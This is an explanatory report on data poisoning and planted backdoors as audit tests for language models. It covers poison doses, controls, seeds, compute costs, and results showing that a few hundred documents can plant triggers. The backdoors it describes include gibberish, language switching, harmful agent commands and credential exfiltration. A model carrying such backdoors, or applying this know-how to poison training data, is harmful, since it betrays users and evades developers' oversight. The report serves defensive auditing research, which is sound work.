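# Data Poisoning and Planted Backdoors as Audit Tests for Language Models

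## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and what could an audit learn from them?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves in a way the poisoner chose. Security researchers studied it as a form of attack before large language models existed. An auditor can also use it as a test, by putting a small, known amount of bad data into a language model's training set, training the model, and measuring what changes. What the auditor learns depends partly on which stage of training includes the bad data, so this section describes the stages first.

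### The stages of training and their data

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the predictions fit the training text. Few developers disclose their training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every training stage. The models are a year old and small compared with the leading commercial ones, but their training stages follow the usual order.

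Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, trained the model on about 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Of these, 76.1% came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from program code. The rest came from mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one that added long documents. By the team's labels, more than half of the selected material is synthetic, or written by language models. Building this base model took over 90% of the project's computing.

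A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. The Olmo 3 team used about 2.3 million such pairs for the reasoning version of the model. Many of the prompts came from public collections, including about 83,000 from WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Other language models wrote most of the answers.

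Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better one. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 200,000 of these comparisons without human judges, taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) summarises an older method, which uses scores from a separate model of human preferences as a reward signal.

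In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes one process that generates the attempts and another that updates the model on them. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The outside inputs at this stage are the tasks and the scoring method.

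These stages differ in who can tamper with them. Anyone can put up a web page, and a crawler may collect it. Poisoning a later stage, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), requires access to parts of the pipeline that ordinary web users lack. However, outsiders can sometimes influence part of the data used in later stages. For instance, members of the public wrote the WildChat prompts, though another model supplied the answers.

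### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained a model on data that included altered documents tying a particular phrase to a change of language. The model then switched from English to German when the phrase was in its input, and otherwise continued in English as normal. The altered documents are the poison, the phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input.

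A trigger can be an odd string of characters or an ordinary feature of text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and describes triggers that consist of a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic. An ordinary name can also be a trigger, in which case users will set off the backdoor without knowing that it exists.

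Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes backdoors as a special case of poisoning, which is right for attacks made through data. An insider can also install a backdoor by changing the training procedure or editing the parameters, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. Many poisoning attacks involve no trigger. The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), for example, aims only to make a classifier commit more errors. An ordinary test will reveal such general damage if it is large enough, but it may miss a backdoor because it is unlikely to contain the trigger.

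Poisoning also differs from a malicious prompt given to a finished model. The prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and its effect ends with the conversation, whereas poison acts during training and affects everyone who later uses the model. Biggio and colleagues already distinguished manipulating the training data from exploiting a classifier after training. The distinction is less clear for backdoors because they also need a special input when the model is used, so in both cases an observer sees a strange phrase followed by bad behaviour. To tell them apart, the auditor can train a matched clean model, which is trained in the same way but without the poison. If the phrase works on that model too, training on the poison did not cause the behaviour. The field uses the term "backdoor" more loosely. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government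 research programme on hidden behaviours in models, counts BadChain as a backdoor attack, but an audit of training should group it with malicious prompts because it needs no access to training data or parameters.

Early poisoning attacks targeted much smaller systems. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In their example runs, one crafted image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a pair of glasses as the trigger in a face recognition system. With about 50 poisoned images in a set of roughly 600,000, the system misidentified people wearing those glasses as a chosen person more than 90% of the time. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*,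 attacked language models of up to 11 billion parameters. About 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples taught a model to read hostile text as positive whenever it contained a chosen phrase, even on kinds of task that the researchers had not poisoned. Later attacks targeted the comparisons and rewards used in later training stages; *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reviews this work. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, still listed as an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could compromise a large language model.

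### What a deliberate insertion can answer

An auditor who plants bad data on purpose can be after any of three things, and they call for different experiments.

One quantity an audit could measure is sensitivity, or how much the model changes per dose of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues' study was similar to such a test. They varied the dose from 20 to 400 poisoned examples, retrained the model for each dose, and compared the results with an unpoisoned model. Results from single runs varied noticeably, so a curve drawn from one run per dose may be unreliable. For the 3-billion-parameter model, averaging three runs per dose produced a mostly steady rise.

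The dose can be measured as the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents, or as the poison rate, which is their share of all the training data. Fendley and colleagues use the rate to define efficiency, the effect an attacker gets for a given amount of poison. Souly and colleagues found that the count mattered far more, and that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. Whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one depends on the unit.

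A second aim is to find out whether the data pipeline removes the insertion. Developers discard most of what they collect. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. Selection by topic and quality left 3.15 billion in the final mix, about one in eighty of the original documents. The team then included the pages it rated highest more than once, up to seven times. A model may therefore train on more or fewer planted documents than the auditor inserted.

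If an auditor plants documents at the start of the pipeline and the finished model behaves normally, either the filters removed the poison or the model trained on it without picking up the behaviour. The auditor can't tell which from the model alone, and has to count the planted documents that remain in the final training mix. Experiments like those of Souly and colleagues, which put the poison straight into that mix, avoid this ambiguity but don't test the filters.

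The third aim is to test the auditors. In a planted-backdoor test, the organisers know the hidden behaviour and record whether the auditors, who have not been told what it is, find it. The amount of poison matters little here as long as the backdoor works. The organisers must confirm that it works before the audit, because if it doesn't, a team that reports finding nothing may be correct.

Planting a backdoor to test an audit differs from inspecting a model for poison that somebody else may have planted. Researchers have many tools for such inspections. Fendley and colleagues describe one that looks for words whose removal makes a prompt more fluent, another that looks for outputs that change unusually little when words are added to the input, and a third that looks for a statistical mark that poisoned data leaves in a model's internal representations. An inspector who finds nothing cannot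 tell whether the model is clean or the inspection missed a backdoor.

Researchers who plant poison themselves know which training examples are poisoned, so they can measure how well a defense finds them. Wan and colleagues tested a filter that discards the examples a model fits worst. Removing half the poison meant discarding 6.3% of the training data. When they scored the examples with a model that had trained for longer, removing half the poison meant discarding 53.2%, because by then the model had also learned the poisoned examples. A developer facing an unknown attacker could not measure this difference. Good results on planted poison are evidence about poison of that kind, but they do not establish that a particular model is free of poison planted by someone else.

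### The basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. In the language example, it is the percentage of triggered prompts that the model continues in German. The rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows per input. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A backdoor that fires 20% of the time on one attempt would then have an 89% success rate if the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success. Two published rates are comparable only if they count attempts the same way.

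A high success rate alone does not establish a backdoor, since a model that always answers in German would score 100%. Researchers can rule this out by also measuring accuracy without the trigger, which Souly and colleagues define as the share of untriggered inputs on which the model does not switch language. Fendley and colleagues use a broader notion, clean performance, which covers how well the model does its ordinary work. The two measures can differ, since a model that never switches language without the trigger might still have become worse at arithmetic. In one experiment by Wan and colleagues, the poisoned model scored 47.4 on ordinary inputs and the unpoisoned one 46.2, so a benchmark of ordinary performance would not have revealed the poisoning.

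Accuracy on near-triggers measures a backdoor's precision by counting how often the model correctly ignores phrases that resemble the trigger. Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test with people wearing glasses other than the trigger pair. A low score means that the model has learned something broader than the poisoner intended, perhaps to react to any unusual phrase. An imprecise backdoor is also easier for an auditor to find by chance.

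Perplexity is used for behaviours with no clear right or wrong. It measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. Souly and colleagues used it for a second harmless backdoor, whose trigger made the model produce gibberish. They compared the model's text with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the backdoor worked. Perplexity would be a poor measure of the switch to German, since fluent German is not gibberish. Testers can measure both the gibberish and the switch to German in a base model, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests usually becomes measurable only after fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse them.

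Each of these results should be compared with the result for a matched clean model. Wan and colleagues also tried to poison a model so that a phrase would make its answers worse on any task. When they poisoned only two training tasks, inserting the phrase into test questions lowered the poisoned model's score by 10.6 points. It also lowered the clean model's score by 8.1 points, so only the remaining 2.5 points were evidence of poisoning. The clean model's score fell because inserting an unrelated name into a question can make the expected answer wrong.

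## How is a poisoning test run, and why does it require retraining?

A sensitivity test compares models trained the same way but with different amounts of bad data. The auditor has to decide most of the design before training starts, because a mistake in the amount of bad data or in the control usually means training the models again.

Two recent studies ran such tests on models trained from scratch. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of up to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that went through every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with poison only in the pretraining data. The finished models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor was meant to make them type a harmful one.

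### Stating the behaviour

The auditor first writes down which behaviour counts as an effect and how to detect it. The behaviour has to be measurable at the stage under test. Souly and colleagues used gibberish and the switch to German in their pretraining experiments because they could measure both repeatedly during pretraining. To test harmful compliance, which shows only in a model that has learned to refuse, they would have had to finish pretraining and then fine-tune each model before getting any results. When a grader rates how harmful an answer is, a more capable model can also score higher merely for being more capable. Measuring the language switch avoids this problem.

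The detection rule also needs checking. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a program to search each output for the harmful command. This search could count garbled commands that would never run, so another language model assessed a sample of the matches. It rated 98.5% of the sampled matches as working commands for one type of trigger and 93.7% for the other.

The auditor must also set the number of attempts per prompt. With one of the triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agents produced the command in 1.8% of single attempts. When the team allowed 32 attempts and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked, the rate was 10.5%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been about 44%. It was lower because the successes were concentrated in some prompts and some training runs. An auditor therefore can't work out one rate from the other and should report both.

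### Choosing the doses

A useful set of doses includes zero and spans the point where the effect appears. Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100 poisoned documents and a reliable one with 250, so the threshold for their gibberish backdoor lies between the two. Locating it more precisely would require testing more doses, each with its own set of training runs.

A dose is easy to misread when a study gives it only in documents or only in tokens. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The lowest dose in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was 2,500 documents, ten times as many. But those documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so the total was roughly 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than in the first study. A test report should state the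 dose in both units, along with the size of the whole training set.

Results also depend on whether the poison replaces clean text or is added to it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, kept every clean document and added poison up to a token budget. If the budget is a fraction *b* of the clean tokens, the poison rate of the mixture is *b*/(1 + *b*), so a budget of 10% gives a rate of 9.1%. They then trained the poisoned and clean models on the same total number of tokens, so a poisoned model processed less clean text than its control. At a poison rate of 0.00016%, the difference is negligible. At 9.1%, some of the damage could come from the missing clean text rather than the poison. This matters for their study because it measures general damage to a model and therefore uses larger doses than backdoor studies do.

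### Inserting the data and training

All three teams inserted their poison at random positions in the pretraining data. Random placement is realistic because someone who publishes a web page can't control when training will reach it. Other placements could change the result. For example, if all the poison comes at the end, no clean training follows that might weaken its effect.

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor also depends on how they are distributed across batches, the groups of texts that a model processes together before each update to its parameters. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned documents to learn the backdoor when many of them were in the same batches. They suspect that the number of separate updates involving poison matters as well as the number of documents, though they did not test this directly.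 In a large training run with a few hundred poisoned documents at random positions, few batches will contain more than one.

Halder and colleagues derived the random positions from the name of each data file, so anyone with the same files can rebuild the same poisoned dataset. With a record of the positions, an auditor can also count how many poisoned documents the model has processed at any point in training and plot the effect against that count, instead of relying only on the final result.

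The test prompts have to be separate from the poison, because otherwise a model that had only memorised a poisoned document could look as if it had learned a general rule. For their language-switch test, Souly and colleagues split a collection of documents in two and used one part for poison and the other for testing. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used test prompts that differed from the poisoned documents in topic and style.

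The auditor varies only the dose between training runs, keeping the model's architecture, the number of tokens, and the schedule for the size of the updates the same. During each run, the auditor saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, to compare models at the same point in training. Halder and colleagues evaluated their models every 500 updates.

### Comparing with a control

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues compared each poisoned model's outputs on the same prompts with and without the trigger. This comparison shows whether the trigger changes the model's output, but not whether the poison is the reason, since the trigger phrase might disturb a clean model too. It also can't show how the poison changed the model's ordinary behaviour, since both sets of outputs come from a poisoned model. If the poison raised the share of bad answers from 1% to 10% on all prompts,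 with or without the trigger, the comparison would show no difference, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the poison had no effect.

A matched clean model solves both problems. With two models and two kinds of prompt, the auditor has four rates, and can calculate the effect of the backdoor as

(poisoned with trigger − poisoned without trigger) − (clean with trigger − clean without trigger).

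The second bracket removes the effect the trigger phrase has on any model, poisoned or not. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, this subtraction left only 2.5 of the 10.6 points. The poison's side effects are a separate quantity, equal to the poisoned model's rate without the trigger minus the clean model's rate without it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measured all four. The clean models never produced the harmful command, with or without the trigger, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs when the trigger was absent. The trigger came inside a short block of extra text, such as a chat message. The untriggered version kept a block of this kind and replaced only the trigger with a neutral identifier. This control is worth copying because it means the extra text can't explain the difference in outputs.

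The 72-model experiment had no models trained without poison, but the models trained with 100 poisoned documents can serve as the comparison because they did not learn the backdoor. Adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. If the phrase alone were enough to produce gibberish, it would have done so in the models with 100 as well. This substitute for clean models works when the effect is this large, but not when the effect is small or there is no trigger. Halder and colleagues, for example, measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting ordinary text, which required clean models as a baseline.

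The control models were trained on clean data that had gone through the same preparation program with the poison budget set to zero, using the same architecture, token budget and schedule as the poisoned models. An older model or one downloaded from the internet would be a poor control, because it would differ from the poisoned model in other ways that could be confused with the effect of the poison. Even a careful match is not exact. If the program joins the documents into one long stream of tokens, inserting a single document shifts all the text after it, so later batches no longer contain quite the same passages. Repeated runs show how much such incidental differences affect the results.

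### Repeating with several seeds

A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters or the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same dose and the same type of trigger. With 32 attempts allowed per prompt, their final success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An auditor with the budget for one run could have reported a fairly weak backdoor or a very strong one, depending on the seed.

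The same study shows that a dose curve can be unreliable without repeated runs. The team had the resources for only one run at each of its lowest doses. The success rate was 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01%, but 1.4% at a rate twenty times lower. The team attributes this reversal to noise, which seems right, so the two points are not evidence of a trend.

Testing each model on more prompts will not help much. With 1,000 prompts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error from the choice of prompts is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, while the spread between the three runs was 59 points. Only more training runs can reduce the uncertainty from that spread, and training is the expensive part of the test.

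Both studies report the lowest and highest results of three pretraining runs. This range is a weak confidence interval for the median outcome (the one that half of all possible runs would exceed), because it contains the median only 75% of the time. Each run has an even chance of landing above or below the median, so the chance that all three land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^3, or 25%. The range would contain the median 94% of the time with five runs and 97% with six. Souly and colleagues used five runs per setting in their fine-tuning tests, where each run takes far less compute, and highlighted the median.

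Unpoisoned models also need repeated training runs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had only one unpoisoned run at each size. On 300 ordinary command-writing tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models began the command correctly 67.2% of the time and the unpoisoned one 64.6%. This 2.6-point difference is not evidence that poisoning improved the model, because the standard error of one such score on 300 tasks is about 2.8 points, before counting any variation between training runs.

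If a behaviour appears on none of 1,000 independent prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,000, or 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). An auditor who writes that a clean model "never" misbehaves should therefore also report how many prompts they tested.

### Why the auditor has to retrain

Training data affects a model only by changing its parameters. For each batch, the training program calculates which small change to the parameters would make that batch more predictable, and then makes the change. In its simplest form, the rule is

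θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t · g(θ_t, B_t).

Here θ_t is the set of all parameters after *t* updates, and B_t is the next batch. The gradient *g* is the direction in which the prediction error on that batch rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η_t sets the size of each step.

The gradient depends on the current parameters, and so on all the training up to that point. A poisoned document in batch 1,000 changes the parameters slightly, which changes the gradient for batch 1,001 even if that batch is clean, and so on to the end of training. The finished parameters result from this whole sequence and do not contain a separate entry for each document that an auditor could add or remove. Even thorough tests on the finished model measure only what this particular dataset produced, so finding out what another dataset would have produced requires training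 a model on it.

A shortcut is to train the finished model a little longer on poisoned documents, but this only tests what happens when the poison comes last. In the pretraining runs of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the learning rate fell from 0.001 to 0.00001, so by the simple rule above, the same gradient would move the parameters a hundred times less at the end than at the peak. Poison that comes last also has no clean text after it. Halder and colleagues found that the relation between the poison rate and the damage keeps shifting during training, which is a reason not to assume that results from one stage apply to another. The shortcut may give similar results to full retraining for some behaviours, but only a comparison with full training runs can establish which.

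A planted-backdoor test also requires some training, because the organisers have to create the backdoor. But they need only one model in which it works, and a short fine-tuning run may be enough. A sensitivity test needs a separately trained model for every dose and every seed.

### Keeping the test model apart

A successful test produces a model that has a working backdoor but otherwise looks normal. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Someone who later found one of these models would have no reason to suspect it from its scores. The auditor should therefore store test models away from production models, label them with what they contain, limit who can open them, and never deploy them.

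The same applies to anything made from a test model. Another team might fine-tune the model for a new purpose, or use it to write training data for other models, as developers now do on a large scale. An auditor should also insert the poisoned documents into a private copy of the training data, because other developers' crawlers may collect documents posted on the public web, and the auditor cannot take them back.

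Further training does not reliably make a test model safe to use. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the success rate of the language-switch backdoor fell only slowly. It also fell at different speeds in different models, even though it had started near 100% in all of them, and the team could not explain the differences.

Auditors can limit the harm if something leaks by choosing a behaviour that would be a nuisance at worst, such as producing gibberish or German after an odd phrase. When a test concerns a dangerous behaviour, they can often measure it without letting it happen. For example, they can search the agents' text for the harmful command without running it.

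Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, on the grounds that these might help an attacker, whereas *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* released its code. Withholding the material is more cautious, but it makes the result harder for others to check by repeating the experiment.

The test model can never go into service, so the developer gets no product from training it. If the settings match, however, the developer's ordinary production model can serve as the clean control, and only the poisoned runs add to the cost.

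### What a test costs

A common rule puts the cost of training at six operations (additions or multiplications) per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use. A model with 13 billion parameters that trains on 260 billion tokens takes 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (260 × 10^9), or about 2 × 10^22 operations.

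Souly and colleagues trained their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter, and each of their two smaller sizes on 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. For each of these eight combinations of size and token budget, they tested three doses with three seeds each, for a total of 72 runs.

| Parameters | Tokens per run (billions) | Runs | Operations for all runs | Share of total |
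|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 | 27 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 | 27 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 140 | 9 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 21% |
| 13 billion | 260 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 72% |
| All | | 72 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 100% |

The nine largest runs account for nearly three quarters of the cost. Extra seeds for the 600-million-parameter models would have cost almost nothing by comparison, so an auditor can measure the noise properly at small sizes even when the budget allows only a few runs at the largest size. Three matched clean runs for each of the eight combinations would have raised the total cost by a third.

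*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 4.5 days on 16 H200s, Nvidia processors for AI data centres. By the six-operations rule, each processor carried out about 3.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, the whole 72-run grid would take 1,000 H200s roughly a week.

Training the largest commercial models takes far more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that some of these models set new performance records. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement as adding that many took "considerably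 less", and passes on a clarification that the count includes post-training.

One run of 10^26 operations would take as much computing as about 400 of the 72-run grids. A full-scale sensitivity test of three doses and a clean control, with three seeds each, would need twelve such runs, or nearly 5,000 grids. A developer would be very unlikely to pay for that. But 1% of the computing for one such run would be enough for four complete grids on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

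### Which stages to rerun

An auditor has to rerun the training stage whose data they change and every later stage that might alter the result. They can skip any earlier stages by starting from a copy of the model saved just before the changed stage. Counting the planted documents that get past the filters requires no training.

The figures below, for one run with the 4-billion-parameter agent, show how much processor time this can save. Each figure is the duration of a stage multiplied by the number of processors.

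| Data under test | Stages to rerun | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, behaviour measurable in the base model | Pretraining | 1,728 |
| Pretraining data, behaviour measurable only in the finished agent | All stages | 1,829 |
| Fine-tuning data | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 101 |
| Preference comparisons | Preference training, reinforcement learning | 39 |
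| Reinforcement-learning tasks or scoring | Reinforcement learning | 36 |

Testing the fine-tuning data takes about one eighteenth as much compute as testing the pretraining data on the finished agent. With three doses, a control and three seeds, the two tests take about 1,200 and 22,000 processor-hours. The ratio varies between developers. Pretraining also accounted for most of the cost of training Olmo 3, but the saving will be smaller for a model trained with much more reinforcement learning.

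An auditor who only wants to know whether fine-tuning can plant a backdoor can also skip the later stages. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on datasets with up to 100,000 clean examples. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per example, the largest of these runs would take about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain their 13-billion-parameter model.

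## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters, almost regardless of the amount of clean text. But that backdoor was simple, and later experiments with harder behaviours needed far more poisoned data, so 250 is not a general threshold.

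### The earlier assumption of a fixed percentage

Researchers used to describe the amount of pretraining poison mainly as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in most experiments. Three of their four attacks used a trigger that was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour certain products or false claims in general. They also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower rates, in tenfold steps down to 0.0001%, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001%.

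All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The experiment could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered, because the two never varied independently.

A fixed percentage of the training data amounts to more poisoned documents when larger models train on more data. A common rule for using computing power efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of them would fill about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, it would be 3.5 million documents. If a backdoor required a fixed percentage, large models would be safer because few attackers could get that much text into the data.

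### Count against rate in 72 models

Souly and colleagues could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data because they varied the amount of clean text. Their larger models trained on more of it, and they trained each of their two smallest model sizes on three different amounts.

The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens the Chinchilla rule recommends for the smallest model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion it recommends for the largest. The largest model still learned the backdoor, even though its poison rate was about 22 times lower. The table gives the rates for some of the other runs, calculated the same way.

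| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Backdoor learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million | 12 | 100 | 0.0014% | No |
| 600 million | 12 | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 600 million | 24 | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 | 100 | 0.00006% | No |
| 13 billion | 260 | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The 600-million-parameter models are the most informative. They did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens, but they did learn it from 250 in 24 billion tokens, which is a lower poison rate. A threshold on the poison rate could not produce this pattern.

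The backdoor's strength varied across model sizes. In curves published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model trained with 250 poisoned documents and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. All of these increases are far above the 50 that counts as a success.

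The curves also show when each model began to learn the backdoor. Perplexity after the trigger started to climb once the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had processed about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and once the smallest model had processed about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just before the larger models would have started to learn, which suggests that the threshold for those sizes is not far above 100.

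These counts refer to documents in the final training mix, and the number needed at the start of the pipeline can be much larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a 2026 study of comments on web pages, estimates that an added comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, so 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 altered pages. Part of that loss occurs because crawlers miss the comment. An auditor who inserts documents after the crawl faces only the text extraction and quality filters, which 7.2% of ordinary comments survived. At that rate, the auditor would have to insert about 3,500 documents for 250 to remain.

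### A second backdoor, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To avoid the computing needed to pretrain new models, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and continued its training for 300 updates at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained at different poison rates had similar attack success rates after processing the same number of poisoned examples. This extends the result to a more specific behaviour, but 300 updates are only about 0.2% of Pythia's full training run.

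In another test, the team started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's training. They trained each one at the same learning rate on entirely poisoned batches. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four such batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor that made it switch to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000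 examples in total. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The dependence on clean data was small but not zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team fitted the formula

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% shows that a hundredfold increase in *n* raises the required *β* by about 17%. The corresponding formula for Llama gives about 11%. A program found these formulas by searching through many possible expressions, and others would fit about as well, so they are only a summary of the range tested.

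Other training choices mattered more. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate, the lowest tested. The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples were too few to plant the Llama backdoor when they came after 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Fewer were enough when the ordinary fine-tuning was shorter, and the team had no good explanation for this. Poison at the end of a run was ineffective if the learning rate fell towards zero during the run. A count of poisoned documents therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the learning rate and where the poison was placed.

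### Harder behaviours

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting a backdoor in an agent depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to do its ordinary work but also send out the user's credentials when the trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model sent out the credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests.

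Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and 750 were not enough when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding, but less strongly than their own fine-tuning tests do, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

The threshold was also about ten times higher than for GPT-3.5 Turbo's switch to German. A more complicated behaviour may explain part of the difference, but the model, the training settings and the definition of success differed too. Chance had a large influence near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so an auditor could not have told from the loss which runs had learned the backdoor.

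The finding that 250 poisoned pretraining documents can plant a backdoor has not carried over to agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports single runs that used 250 documents to try to teach models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to type a harmful command. None of the models produced the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents, models produced it on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

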